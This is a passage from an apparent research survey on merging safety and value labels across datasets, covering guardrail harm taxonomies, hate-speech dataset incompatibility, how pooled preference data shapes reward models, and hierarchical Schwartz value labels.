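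A specialist model scores more than ten points higher than the single model on agent safety at either size. This makes sense because judging an agent requires checking its actions against the user's permissions, and the text alone may look harmless. But on social risks, which include hate speech and discrimination, the 8B single model beats the specialist, seemingly because training on other harms helps. The evidence therefore supports interference for some threats, but not as a general rule.

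Another experiment suggests that some of the benefit comes simply from using several models. The researchers trained five models, each on all the categories, that differed only in their random starting points, and used a router to choose among them. Combining two of these models slightly outperformed RouteGuard on macro F1 when the router was small, but RouteGuard did better when the router was larger.

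If the interference argument is right, it counts against the merged hate category. A classifier for that category has to recognise both crude insults and courteous exclusion, which are worded very differently, so the argument for giving threats separate boundaries would apply to these two as well.

### Categories inherited through reuse

Developers who build on GuardZoo will probably adopt its categories along with its conversations. Eight of its 15 category names are nearly identical to names in BeaverTails, including "misinformation on ethics, laws and safety". The BeaverTails guide counts false information as unsafe only when it bears on one of those subjects, and marks an invented account of a Ukrainian election as safe. WildGuardMix has a broader category for false or misleading information. GuardZoo's misinformation score may therefore cover a narrower problem than readers assume.

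Interviews by Alvarado Garcia and colleagues show how this happens. Ten of the 22 practitioners they interviewed reused existing datasets. One took malicious questions from BeaverTails, which meant working with its 14 categories. Another used OpenAI's moderation tool to filter conversations, then kept the prompts whose responses Llama Guard classified as unsafe, and so adopted the definitions behind both tools. A third said his project had "inherited" its definition of toxicity from the paper behind the classifier it used.

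Some did make changes. One removed 100 copyright prompts from a benchmark because its labels didn't match his understanding of copyright. Another focused on illegal activity because he thought fake celebrity news was less serious. Both decisions are reasonable, but later users of the data would need to know about them.

Alvarado Garcia and colleagues recommend defining risks with experts and affected groups instead of using generic taxonomies. None of the 22 people they interviewed had worked with specialists from outside computer science on red teaming. Fifteen were doctoral students and only three came from industry, so the interviews are weaker evidence of what large AI companies do.

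Reuse also makes a pooled dataset less varied than its list of sources suggests. BeaverTails' questions come largely from Anthropic's red-team data, and WildGuardMix includes prompts from the same collection. In *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets*, Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru (2026) found a more extreme case in Swahili, where a resource of 101,014 labelled items consisted of three corpora they had already counted.

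### Earlier attempts to merge hate-speech datasets

Researchers who study online abuse encountered these problems years before guardrail models existed. In *Toxic, Hateful, Offensive or Abusive?*, Fortuna, Soler-Company and Wanner (2020) compared six English datasets from Twitter, Facebook and Wikipedia. They read the definitions, gave matching categories a common name, then checked whether the texts in those categories were similar.

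To do this, they turned each message into a list of numbers representing its words and averaged the lists for each category. Similar categories should have similar averages. They had given the same name to "sexism" in one Twitter dataset and "misogynous" in another because they found no clear difference between the two in the literature. But the sexist tweets were closer to Wikipedia comments labelled "toxic" than to the misogynous tweets.

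They also ran Perspective API, a toxicity classifier from Google and Jigsaw, on the six datasets. It recognised "aggression" on Facebook less well than "toxicity" elsewhere, and Fortuna and colleagues concluded that the two categories can't be merged. This doesn't quite follow, since the Facebook category includes covert aggression, such as politely phrased sarcasm, which is hard for any classifier to detect. The word averages reflect topic and platform as well as meaning. But the definitions differ enough to support the paper's broader conclusion that most of the public datasets were incompatible.

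Fortuna and colleagues recommended clear definitions, fewer new names for old concepts, and hierarchical labels. But a hierarchy is useful only if it is applied consistently. In the Wikipedia dataset, insults were supposed to be a type of toxicity, but 301 comments were labeled as insults and not as toxic.

Later work repeated much of this advice. *Towards generalisable hate speech detection* (2021) also recommended clear definitions and either hierarchical labels or several labels per item. Khurana, Vermeulen and colleagues (2022), in *Hate Speech Criteria*, questioned whether one definition could serve everyone. They broke hate speech into five aspects, including the target group and the likely consequences, and argued that the task should determine how broad the definition is. On that view, two datasets can define hate speech differently and both be right, which is a reason to check their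 purposes before merging them.

*A Survey of Machine Learning Models and Datasets for the Multi-label Classification* (2025) still found inconsistent definitions and a wide range of label sets. *Towards a comprehensive taxonomy of online abusive language informed by machine leaning* (2025) built a new taxonomy from existing labels, merging those that were redundant or misspelled. Correcting a misspelling loses no information, but deciding that a label is redundant requires the kind of reading that Fortuna and colleagues did.

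Onuoha and colleagues have the most careful procedure. They found at least ten incompatible labeling schemes in safety datasets covering Hausa, Swahili and French, and mapped them to six harms. They matched labels by definition, never by name alone. When a label covered two harms, they recorded both and noted the overlap, as with "offensive" in a Hausa dataset that mixed hate speech with harassment. They also kept the original wording of every scheme, so anyone who disagrees with a mapping can redo it.

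### Safe or unsafe

The simplest way to combine safety datasets is to reduce every label to safe or unsafe. This is often enough for a filter that either blocks a message or lets it through. Rao and colleagues trained a guardrail to answer three yes/no questions: whether the prompt is harmful, whether the response is harmful, and whether the model refused. Used as a filter, it cut the success rate of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) from 79.8% to 2.4%. Binary labels also let builders include datasets whose labels don't specify the type of harm.

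Binary labeling gives the same label to a request for help with suicide, where the person may need a crisis line, and a request for help with hacking, which needs a refusal. Among GuardZoo's single-category unsafe items, reducing the 15 categories to "unsafe" loses about 3.35 bits per item, far more than merging hate speech with discrimination.

A guardrail can also get a good binary score while failing completely on a rare harm. Only 70 of the 10,647 single-category items are about child abuse, so a guardrail that missed all 70 and caught everything else would still find 99.3% of the unsafe items.

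A binary label also does not record how serious the harm is or whose policy makes the content unsafe. *SafeAtlas-VL* uses a five-level scale instead, and Qwen3Guard's "controversial" label at least marks items on which policies may differ.

Narrow categories can make the binary label more reliable. Ji and colleagues first asked annotators to judge whether a question and its answer were harmful. The annotators disagreed so often, particularly on subjects such as gun control, that much of the data was unusable. The team then had annotators check each pair against 14 harms and marked it safe only if none applied. Agreement in quality checks rose by about 15%. The annotators also gained experience and received feedback over the same months, so the categories may not explain the whole increase.

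## Preference datasets pooled to train one reward model

GuardZoo had harm labels to compare before merging them, but most preference datasets have no value labels. A developer who pools two of them can therefore lose the values behind the choices without changing any preference labels.

### From choices to rewards

Developers usually train a reward model with the Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 method for ranking items from paired comparisons. It assumes that the probability of preferring response A to response B depends only on the difference between their scores, or rewards:

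P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

The right-hand side is the logistic function. It turns a gap of −2.20 into a probability of 10%, a gap of 0 into 50%, a gap of 1 into 73% and a gap of 2.20 into 90%. Adding the same amount to every reward leaves the gaps unchanged, so the probabilities stay the same.

Training adjusts the rewards to reduce the loss −log P(chosen response preferred to rejected response) for each comparison. If many raters compare responses A and B and a share p choose A, the best-fitting value for A's reward minus B's is ln(p / (1 − p)). Real datasets seldom repeat a comparison that often, so the model has to generalise from similar prompts and responses.

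### The shared bonus in two datasets

Suppose a user asks how to divide the $1,000 bonus. Response A recommends the equal split, and response B recommends the $800/$200 split by work. In one dataset, the raters cared about equality, and 90% chose A. In the other, they cared about desert, and 90% chose B.

| Training data | Share choosing the equal split | Reward gap, A minus B |
|---|---|---|
| Equality dataset alone | 90% | +2.20 |
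| Desert dataset alone | 10% | −2.20 |
| Both, in equal numbers | 50% | 0 |
| Both, two to one for the equality dataset | 63% | +0.55 |
| Both, ten to one for the equality dataset | 83% | +1.57 |

When the datasets are pooled, their relative sizes determine which split the reward model favors. Here it favors equality over desert because one team collected more comparisons than the other, and nobody had to decide that equality matters more. Later training can also exaggerate a small lead, because training a language model to earn high rewards pushes it toward recommending the equal split nearly every time, even if only 63% of the raters chose it.

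A gap of 0 is also ambiguous, because an even split could come from two opposed groups or from people who had no preference. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues that a reward model trained on aggregated data can't distinguish unanimous agreement among annotators from an even split. That seems too strong, since unanimous choices produce a large gap and an even split produces none.

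Pooling can even produce data that no set of rewards fits. For example, a third response could be to toss a coin for the whole bonus. In the equality dataset, 90% choose the equal split over the $800/$200 split, and 90% choose the $800/$200 split over the coin toss. The two reward gaps add up to 4.39, so about 99% should choose the equal split over the coin toss. In the desert dataset, 90% choose the $800/$200 split over each alternative, so the equal split and the coin toss are tied.

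If we pool the datasets equally, the equal split and the $800/$200 split are tied, so the reward model must give them the same reward. But the $800/$200 split beats the coin toss 90% of the time and the equal split beats it only 74% of the time, which requires different rewards. Collecting more data of the same kind would not resolve this conflict. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) reports the same problem in simulations, where each type of annotator follows a logistic model but the pooled choices may not.

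### When value labels make a difference

A standard reward model receives only the prompt and the response. If the bonus comparisons had the labels "equality" and "desert", changing both labels to "fairness" would not change the rewards. The labels matter only if the developer uses them in training, and there are four main ways to do that.

| Use of the label | With separate labels | With both labels merged into "fairness" |
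|---|---|---|
| Input to the reward model | The gap is +2.20 for equality and −2.20 for desert | There is one gap, set by the mixture of data |
| Weight on each comparison | The developer can correct a two-to-one imbalance | The developer can't weight the two separately |
| Filter | The developer can train on desert alone | The developer must keep both or drop both |
| Separate scores | Each response gets an equality score and a desert score | Each response gets one fairness score |

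With separate scores, the developer has to decide how much each value should count. If the developer averages the two scores equally, the gap is 0, as in the equal pool. Unlike the pool, this average doesn't change when one team collects more data, and the developer can adjust it for a particular use.

*Multi-dimensional Preference Alignment by Conditioning Reward Itself* (2025) uses labels as inputs to an image generator. For a pair in which one image looks better but matches the request less well, the generator receives +1 for aesthetics and −1 for meaning. The paper reports that this single model is about as accurate on each dimension as models trained on that dimension alone.

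Weighting the training comparisons can also have a large effect. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (Driss, Frick and colleagues, 2026) trained a reward model on 155,577 comparisons by users of Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. A small, carefully chosen target dataset was used to learn how much each comparison should count. This reduced the loss on new examples of science, mathematics and coding questions by 15%, to 0.578.

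The unweighted model's loss must then have been about 0.68, compared with 0.69 for a model that always predicts 50%. By this measure, the unweighted pool was almost useless for those questions. The experiment concerns subject matter and data quality, not values. If the method were applied to the bonus, it would favour whichever principle the people behind the target dataset held, so choosing that dataset would be a value judgement.

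Recording the context can work as well as recording the value. If the equality comparisons were about housemates sharing a prize and the desert comparisons were about sales staff, an ordinary reward model could learn both gaps from prompts that mention the setting. Its accuracy on the bonus would rise from 50% in the equal pool to 90%. Adding the name of the source dataset would have the same effect here, because the raters in each dataset mostly followed one principle. The name would be less useful if both datasets contained a mixture of principles.

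A practical drawback of using value labels as inputs is that the reward model needs them whenever it scores a response. Someone has to decide whether a new request about a bonus calls for equality or desert, and the user may not have specified which.

### Hidden context and the Borda count

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects raters' choices but isn't an input to the reward model, such as the rater's identity, a passing mood or the criterion the rater was told to apply. In the bonus example, the hidden context is the principle of fairness.

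A reward model trained on pooled preference datasets provably ranks responses by their Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often, on average, it would beat the others. The proof assumes unlimited data, a model flexible enough to give each response any reward, and an equal chance of comparing any two responses. Real datasets meet these conditions only approximately.

To see how this differs from majority rule, suppose the third option is a $650/$350 compromise instead of a coin toss. Sixty percent of the raters rank the $800/$200 split first, the compromise second and the equal split last. The other 40% rank the compromise first, the equal split second and the $800/$200 split last.

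| Response | Beats the other two responses | Average |
|---|---|---|
| $650/$350 | 40% and 100% | 70% |
| $800/$200 | 60% and 60% | 60% |
| $500/$500 | 40% and 0% | 20% |

The compromise gets the highest reward, although 60% of raters prefer the $800/$200 split to it. Without the equal split among the responses, the $800/$200 split would have won. The outcome therefore depends partly on which responses the dataset contains, and pooling changes that too.

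Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that the rule gives annotators an incentive to misreport their preferences. If the 60% falsely ranked the compromise last, its average would fall to 40% and the $800/$200 split would win.

The Borda count also gives little weight to how much a choice matters to people. In an example from the paper, a company asks users of its college admissions chatbot whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Most users have high incomes and would rather see something else. If 80% of users lose 1 point from seeing the information and 20% gain 10 points, the average gain is 1.2 points, but a reward model trained on their choices would score showing it below the alternative.

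Some of the paper's results are more favourable to pooling. If hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every response, the reward model normally ranks responses by their average value to raters, as we would want. Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that giving more weight to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

Pooling is safest when the groups agree. If every rater prefers one response to another, the preferred response must have the higher Borda count, so pooling preserves values that all the groups share. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) builds on the theorem and treats comparisons whose answer is consistent across contexts separately from the rest. Almost everyone who compares ways to divide the bonus would reject giving it all to the manager's nephew, and pooling gives a model more examples of that judgment.

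### Pooling helpfulness and harmlessness

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the effect of hidden context on HH-RLHF. Raters chose the more helpful and honest response in half of the comparisons and the more harmless one in the other half. The researchers trained one reward model on each half and one on both. The combined model had no information about which criterion the raters had used.

They then collected jailbreak prompts, each with a safe response and a harmful one. The jailbreak rate is the share of prompts for which the reward model scores the harmful response higher. For ordinary requests, they also measured how often each model agreed with raters about which response was more helpful.

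| Reward model | Jailbreak rate | Helpfulness accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness data only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both, scored cautiously | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The researchers conclude that combining two competing objectives in one reward model is a cause of jailbreaks. This holds when the pooled model is compared with the one trained only on harmlessness, but that model judges helpfulness no better than chance. Compared with the helpfulness model, pooling halved the jailbreak rate and lowered accuracy by 4.4 points. A fairer test would compare pooling with two separate scores combined by a fixed rule, but the published results don't include one.

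The cautious model in the last row uses the method the paper is named after, which estimates a range of possible rewards for each response instead of a single reward. A response that is helpful but harmful gets a wide range, because the two groups of raters would judge it differently. The researchers then scored each response by the bottom 1% of its range. Without this step, the same model had a jailbreak rate of 32.1%, so estimating the range was not enough.

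The method can also reveal that information is missing from the data. In one version, the responses explained 89% of the variation in estimated reward for helpfulness data and 77% for harmlessness data, but only 53% when the two were combined. A developer who lost the records of which criterion was used could still detect a conflict, but would have to read examples to learn what it was about.

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found a similar loss in a later experiment on seven language models, reported in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*. They asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate responses for toxicity, emotional awareness and three other qualities. They trained the models with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which applies the Bradley–Terry formula directly to the language model, without a separate reward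 model.

Training on the toxicity ratings alone reduced toxicity by 0.243 on the study's scale. Training on toxicity and emotional awareness together reduced it by 0.159, which is about a third less and barely more than training on emotional awareness alone. Emotional awareness improved by about the same amount with or without the toxicity ratings.

### Auditing the values in preference data

Before pooling datasets, a developer can check what each one rewards. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) distinguish between the preferences a dataset can measure and those its annotators express. If both responses in every pair divide a bonus equally, the dataset can't measure a preference between equality and desert, whatever its annotators believe. The paper examines seven datasets and finds that a few human-interpretable features account for most of the preference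 signal.

*Feedback Forensics* (2025) reports that people comparing chatbots in general arena data don't appear to favour responses that are polite, are less harmful or raise ethical considerations, although the annotators of the other datasets it examined do. Adding a large arena dataset to a small safety dataset could therefore weaken the preference for harmless responses.

Obi and colleagues designed their *Value Imprint* audit to find such differences in values. They derived its taxonomy of seven headings from 120 articles on ethics and values. The heading for justice and rights covers equality, impartiality, fairness, equity, inclusion, autonomy, dignity, and human and animal rights, but doesn't list desert (what a person deserves). A question about buying a slave and one about hitting a dog both come under this heading.

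A reward model that received these labels could learn to treat justice differently from the search for information, for example. But the labels wouldn't let it distinguish an appeal to equal shares from an appeal to equal rights, and an appeal to what people deserve would have no obvious label. The audit also labels each item with only its dominant value, so a response that is both fair and kind is labeled as only one of the two.

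Obi and colleagues labelled items by hand, then trained a classifier and applied it to three complete datasets. It assigned 1.76% of responses in HH-RLHF to justice and rights, compared with 0.17% in Alpaca GPT-4 and 0.04% in WebGPT. That is about eight of WebGPT's 19,578 items, too few to teach a model much about justice. When they checked 500 of the classifier's labels, 84% were correct.

In HH-RLHF, the value categories have almost the same shares among chosen and rejected responses. Justice and rights accounts for 1.76% of both, and information seeking for 31.71% of chosen and 31.82% of rejected responses. Differences within individual pairs could cancel out in these totals. But the labels probably describe the topic of a conversation more than the reason for the rater's choice, since both responses follow the same conversation. The classifier also processes at most 128 tokens, which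 in a long conversation may not include the part where the two responses differ.

In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025) audited a reward model instead of a dataset. They used GPT-4 to mark each text in HH-RLHF for 19 features, such as harmlessness and eloquence, and estimated how much each feature adds to the reward. A version of the model trained on three other datasets scored harmless text 0.85 points lower than harmful text, other things being equal. A version trained on those three datasets plus HH-RLHF scored harmless text 2.09 points higher than harmful text.

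In 26% of pairs, the model still gave the higher reward to the response that raters had rejected, even after training on HH-RLHF. Conflicting values may explain some of these cases, but raters also make mistakes. GPT-4 agreed with the raters on only 34% of the pairs where the model disagreed with them both before and after training. The same kind of audit could measure how much a pooled model rewards equality and desert, if those features are marked separately.

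### Measuring conflict between objectives

In *Hummer*, Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2024) propose a measure of how much the objectives in a preference dataset conflict. They first train a reward model on the whole dataset. For each objective, they then copy the model, train the copy further on that objective alone, and record how much its performance on the other objectives falls. They count any gains as zero, square the falls, and average the results.

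Suppose extra training on equality lowers performance on desert by 12 points, and extra training on desert lowers performance on equality by 5. The conflict score is (144 + 25) / 2 = 84.5, which is close to the score of HH-RLHF.

| Dataset | Objectives | Conflict score | Square root |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 2 | 85.0 | 9.2 |
| UltraFeedback | 4 | 67.2 | 8.2 |
| Hummer | 6 | 9.0 | 3.0 |

Jiang and colleagues describe the older datasets' scores as eight to ten times higher than Hummer's. The scores are based on squared falls in performance, which makes the difference look larger. If they measured performance in percentage points, the square roots give a typical fall of eight or nine points in the older datasets and three in Hummer.

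Hummer was built from UltraFeedback using GPT-4. The model proposed objectives for 400 sampled pairs, then reduced them to six, including accuracy, depth, tone and empathy, that were chosen to conflict as little as possible. It then assigned each pair to the objective on which the two responses differed most. The low score is therefore partly due to the choice of compatible objectives. That choice is reasonable for a general assistant, but a developer who needs both equality and desert can't avoid the conflict between them by choosing tone and depth instead.

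The conflict score also depends on the labels. If a developer merges equality and desert into a single fairness objective, the score no longer reflects cases where extra training lowers one and raises the other. The dataset's score could improve even though raters still disagree about the bonus, just as merging categories can raise a classifier's F1.

Jiang and colleagues find that datasets with more objectives have lower conflict scores, and suggest that finer objectives may reduce conflict. This would be evidence against merging, but the comparison covers only HH-RLHF, UltraFeedback and two versions of Hummer, which Jiang and colleagues designed for low conflict. The jailbreak results are also mixed, since the reward models trained on these datasets all started with a jailbreak rate of about 46%, but extra training on one objective raised it by up to 10.4 percentage points for UltraFeedback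 and at most 3.2 for Hummer.

The researchers also tested rare objectives, using a training set in which four objectives had ten times as many examples as tone and specificity. A model trained on the simple mixture did well on some of the common objectives but failed on the two rare ones. The researchers got better results by measuring performance during training and drawing more examples from whichever objectives were behind. This method needs a label for each objective, so if desert (what people deserve) is rare and merging has relabeled it "fairness", the developer can't draw more examples of it.

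### Keeping ratings and value groups apart

Other experiments have tested what happens when developers keep more of the original ratings. In a study by Ali and colleagues, about three people rated each of 1,761 responses, and they disagreed in 85% of cases. The researchers trained models on the toxicity ratings after processing the disagreements in different ways.

| Treatment of the ratings | Reduction in toxicity |
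|---|---|
| Keep every rating, five-point scale | 0.242 |
| Average the ratings | 0.229 |
| Take the majority vote | 0.158 |
| Pick one rater | 0.146 |
| Keep only unanimous cases | 0.039 |
| Keep every rating, three-point scale | 0.225 |
| Keep every rating, yes/no scale | 0.198 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity by about 53% more than majority voting did, and using a five-point scale reduced it by about 22% more than using yes/no labels. The amount of data may explain part of the first difference, since keeping every rating produces several training examples per response. But averaging the ratings did almost as well with only one example per response, so the minority ratings evidently contained useful information. The yes/no version lost data as well as detail because it dropped neutral ratings. These results concern coarser ratings of a single quality, not merged value categories.

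*FGD-Align*, by Pan, Yu and colleagues, reports that annotators disagree on 39% of comparisons in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. Its method first combines the annotators' ratings within each criterion, such as helpfulness, truthfulness or harmlessness, and only then combines the criteria into a number between 0 and 1 that shows how strongly the group prefers a response. When this number is near 0.5, the model is trained not to favour either response strongly.

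Criteria on which annotators agree more receive more weight. This makes sense if disagreement comes from carelessness, but it could leave contested values with little influence. If kappa were 0.6 for truthfulness and 0.1 for fairness, fairness would receive a seventh of the combined weight. If annotators disagreed about fairness because some believed in equality and others in giving people what they deserve, their disagreement would reduce the influence of both views.

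*Labels have Human Values* (Parappan and Henao, 2026) comes closest to testing value labels in a reward model. Its model receives the value group along with the text and learns how consistent each group's choices are. When a group's choices are less predictable, the model can divide the reward gap by a larger number, which brings the predicted probability closer to 50%. The goal is for the probabilities to be well calibrated within each group, so that responses given a 70% chance of being preferred are preferred about 70% of the time.

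They tested this on HH-RLHF with the *Value Imprint* labels. The new model predicted 64% of choices correctly, compared with 61% for a model that did not account for values. The calibration slope, which is 1 when predicted probabilities are neither too close to 50% nor too far from it, improved from 1.13 to 1.00 and varied less between value groups. The gain in accuracy is small, perhaps because the labels reflect the topic of a conversation more than the reason for a choice.

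Parappan and Henao used only the broad headings, so their results support giving a reward model some value labels but can't show whether finer ones would help more. To find out, a researcher could ask raters whether equality or desert guided each choice, then train three reward models on the same comparisons: one with those labels, one with a single fairness label and one with none. The test cases would need to include disputes like the one over the bonus, where the two principles lead to different answers.

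## Schwartz's values: labels kept at several levels of a hierarchy

To test whether fine labels help a reward model, a researcher needs fine and coarse labels for the same texts. A hierarchical schema provides both, because each item keeps its narrow label, which determines the broader ones. The best-developed examples use the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of values.

### A circle of values

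In 1992 Schwartz described a circle of ten basic values: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism (concern for all people and for nature), which lies next to self-direction. Neighbouring values are compatible. For example, someone pursuing achievement can often gain power by the same actions. Values on opposite sides conflict, so a person who wants power over others will find it hard to treat them all as equals.

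Schwartz also sorted the ten values into four broader groups. Openness to change (self-direction and stimulation) lies opposite conservation (security, conformity and tradition). Self-enhancement (achievement and power) lies opposite self-transcendence (benevolence and universalism). Hedonism sits on the border between openness to change and self-enhancement. A later version of the theory has 19 narrower values, including humility and face (concern for one's reputation).

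Merging values from opposite sides of the circle is probably more harmful than merging neighbours. Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of texts about power, achievement and universalism. Merging power with either of the others loses 1 bit per merged text, because conditional entropy depends only on how common the labels are. But a manager whose request for advice is labelled "power or achievement" probably wants to get ahead, while one whose request is labelled "power or universalism" might want more control over the team or might want to give everyone an equal say.

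When scores are averaged, the formula used earlier for equality and proportionality, (1 − r)/2, gives a larger loss for opposite values than for neighbours. The average would leave 25% of the variation in each value unexplained for two neighbours that correlate at 0.5, and 75% for two opposites that correlate at −0.5. The loss is larger for opposites because a person who cares intensely about one and not at all about the other gets the same average as a person who cares moderately about both.

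Neighbouring values can be hard to tell apart. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *MoVa*, had a language model score the 40 items of a Schwartz questionnaire and found that 17 fitted two or three values. One item about being curious, which measures self-direction, also scored 0.9 out of 1 for stimulation.

### Fifty-four values in twenty categories

Johannes Kiesel and colleagues published the Webis-ArgValues-22 dataset of 5,270 arguments in 2022. *The Touché23-ValueEval Dataset for Identifying Human Values behind Arguments* (Mirzakhmedova, Kiesel and colleagues, 2023) expanded it to 9,324 arguments, drawing on sources that include debate exercises, a European Union consultation and Islamic religious texts. Each argument has a premise, a conclusion and a stance for or against. The taxonomy groups 54 narrow values, such as "have privacy" and "be just", into 20 categories based on Schwartz's,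 and groups those categories into his broader ones.

Three crowdworkers answered a yes/no question about each argument for each of the 54 values, giving 774,360 answers for the 4,780 new arguments. The researchers used software that estimates how reliable each annotator is to combine the answers, then checked 727 arguments by hand. A competition built on the data scored only the 20 categories, but the organisers still collected the narrow labels so that other people could use them.

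This was a lot of work for labels that the competition didn't score. According to *Will Annotators Disagree?* (2025), annotators of the original Webis data spent an average of 2 minutes and 40 seconds on each argument, or about three seconds per value. Asking only about the 20 categories would take one minute at the same pace. It would also raise measured agreement, for example where annotators differ only over "have equality" and "be just", which both belong to "universalism: concern".

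That category covers equality (16.7% of arguments), being just (24.0%) and a world at peace (7.3%). Merging equality with being just loses about 0.98 bits per label, ignoring arguments that have both labels. This is about the same as the loss from merging equality and proportionality in the Reddit data.

Even the 54 narrow labels don't include one specifically for desert, meaning what a person deserves. Mirzakhmedova and colleagues give six examples of arguments that appeal to being just. One objects that torturing everyone accused of rape would mean torturing innocent people, which is about desert. Another says that courts upheld strong state powers when epidemics threatened white Americans, which is about equal treatment. Keeping labels at every level of the hierarchy can't preserve this distinction, because the annotators didn't label it.

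The classifier results from the original Webis data show that comparing accuracy between levels can be misleading. BERT's accuracy was 0.92 on the narrow values and 0.84 on the categories, but this doesn't mean that the narrow values were easier to predict. A program that always predicted that a value was absent would have scored 0.92 and 0.82, since one that always predicted that it was present scored 0.08 and 0.18. BERT had learned something, but it found only 19% of the cases in which a narrow value was present.

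F1 has the opposite bias. If a label applies to a share p of the items, a program that always answers yes without reading the text gets an F1 of 2p/(1 + p). That is 0.15 for a narrow value of average frequency and 0.31 for an average category, so merging roughly doubles the program's score.

### Better scores on an easier question

*Do Schwartz Higher-Order Values Help Sentence-Level Human Value Detection?* (Yeste and Rosso, 2026) reports scores at two levels for ValueEval'24, a successor dataset of 74,231 sentences labelled with the 19 values of the later theory. The original annotations also record whether a value is attained or constrained, but Yeste and Rosso drop this distinction. They compute eight broad labels from the narrow ones, applying a broad label whenever at least one of its narrow values applies. Four of the broad labels are the groups above, and the other four are the halves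 produced by two ways of dividing the circle.

The scores below come from small classifiers based on DeBERTa, a variant of BERT. The last column shows the average F1 of the narrow values in each group.

| Broad group | Narrow values in it | F1 for the broad label | Average F1 for the narrow values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-protection | 10 | 0.62 | 0.32 |
| Social focus | 10 | 0.59 | 0.33 |
| Growth | 11 | 0.54 | 0.29 |
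| Personal focus | 9 | 0.54 | 0.31 |
| Self-transcendence | 6 | 0.53 | 0.30 |
| Conservation | 7 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Self-enhancement | 5 | 0.48 | 0.34 |
| Openness to change | 4 | 0.34 | 0.24 |

Schwartz's values provide about the strongest case for coarse labels. Annotators can apply coarse labels faster and more consistently, and classifiers predict each one better than the narrow values it contains. The larger models tested so far haven't removed the difficulty. In tests by Chen and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini, prompted without any training on the data, reached an F1 of only 0.44 on the American part of the Webis data. A political scientist who wants to track appeals to conservation across thousands of speeches would be right to prefer one usable score to poor scores for the seven values within that category.

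The broad classifier, with its higher score, is the better choice if the political scientist only needs to detect conservation. But its score of 0.50 for conservation doesn't help if the question is whether speeches appeal to national security or to religious tradition.

Part of the increase also comes from how often the categories appear. Conservation appears in about 20% of sentences and openness in about 8%, so always answering yes would score 0.33 on conservation and 0.15 on openness. The classifiers beat those scores by 0.17 and 0.19. By this comparison, they do about equally well on both categories, although Yeste and Rosso suggest that models recognise the language of rules and tradition more reliably than the language of novelty.

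In the same paper, one score rose because the task became easier. A filter removed sentences that seemed to express no value, and the researchers scored the broad labels only on the remaining sentences. On the validation data, the F1 for growth and self-protection rose from 0.58 to 0.77. On the full test data, with the filter's mistakes included, it was 0.58 with or without the filter.

A fairer test of coarse labels would be to train one classifier on the broad labels and another on the narrow ones, convert the second classifier's predictions into broad labels, and score both against the same broad labels. If the second classifier did as well as the first, merging the training labels would have gained nothing.

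A hierarchy can also make a classifier miss values if the classifier follows it too rigidly. Yeste and Rosso tried predicting the broad label first and then allowing only the narrow values inside it. This method can't find any narrow value that the second step would miss on its own, and it loses those that the first step wrongly rules out. If the broad classifier finds 70% of openness sentences and the narrow one finds 60% of those about self-direction, with independent errors, the two together find 42% of the self-direction sentences. In their experiments, the best two-step system scored below the best single classifier in seven of the eight groups. The differences were at most 0.018, and each came from one training run, so the safest reading is that the extra step didn't help.

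### Pooling at the finest level each dataset supports

A hierarchy lets a builder combine datasets with different levels of detail. Each item keeps the narrowest label its annotators gave it, and the builder computes broader labels when needed. For example, "fairness" could be the parent of "equality" and "desert". The table reuses three of the invented texts from the start and adds the ambiguous complaint about the bonus.

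| Text | Stored label | Example of fairness? | Use in telling equality from desert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split the inheritance evenly. | Fairness > equality | Yes | Example of equality |
| Nobody who skips shifts should get the bonus. | Fairness > desert | Yes | Example of desert |
| The bonus wasn't fair. | Fairness | Yes | None |
| Don't leave the dog out in the cold. | Care | No | Example of neither |

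The annotator can label the third text "fairness" without having to guess at a narrower value. The builder can still use it to train a fairness classifier, and can use the first two texts for both tasks. With the moral foundations corpora, the builder would train on Twitter and Reddit together for fairness, but only on Reddit's positive examples for equality and proportionality. The three projects that merged the corpora could have had a shared fairness label without discarding Reddit's distinction.

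The rule is to compute coarse labels from fine ones, not the reverse, with one exception that is useful for training. If an annotator decides that a text isn't about fairness at all, it can't be about equality or proportionality either, so the coarse "no" applies to both child labels. That holds only if the two datasets mean the same thing by fairness. Annotators of the Twitter corpus marked the "No justice, no peace" tweet as non-moral, but the Reddit guide assigns it to proportionality, so a "no" for proportionality would be a false negative.

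Converting probabilities takes slightly more care than converting labels. If a classifier gives a text a 40% chance of being about equality and a 30% chance of being about desert, the chance that it is about at least one of them is between 40% and 70%, and is 58% if the two are independent. To get an exact figure, a builder needs to estimate how often texts express both.

### VALUEFLOW and a shared space for four theories

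*VALUEFLOW* (Kim, Hyeon and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea of stopping partway down a tree to Schwartz's values, moral foundations theory, the philosopher W. D. Ross's list of seven moral duties, and a classification of human rights. Its sources include the Reddit corpus, Social Chemistry 101, and the Touché arguments.

Seven language models place each text in a theory's tree by voting on the best branch at each level. The researchers accept a branch if at least five models choose it or if it leads by two votes. Otherwise they ask the models again with "neutral" as an option, and people decide the remaining cases. Voting continues down the tree until it reaches the bottom or the models choose neutral, and the whole path becomes the text's label.

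Kim and colleagues then train an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that similar texts get similar lists. For a text i and another text j with the same label at a given level, the loss is

−log( e^(s_ij) / Σ e^(s_ia) )

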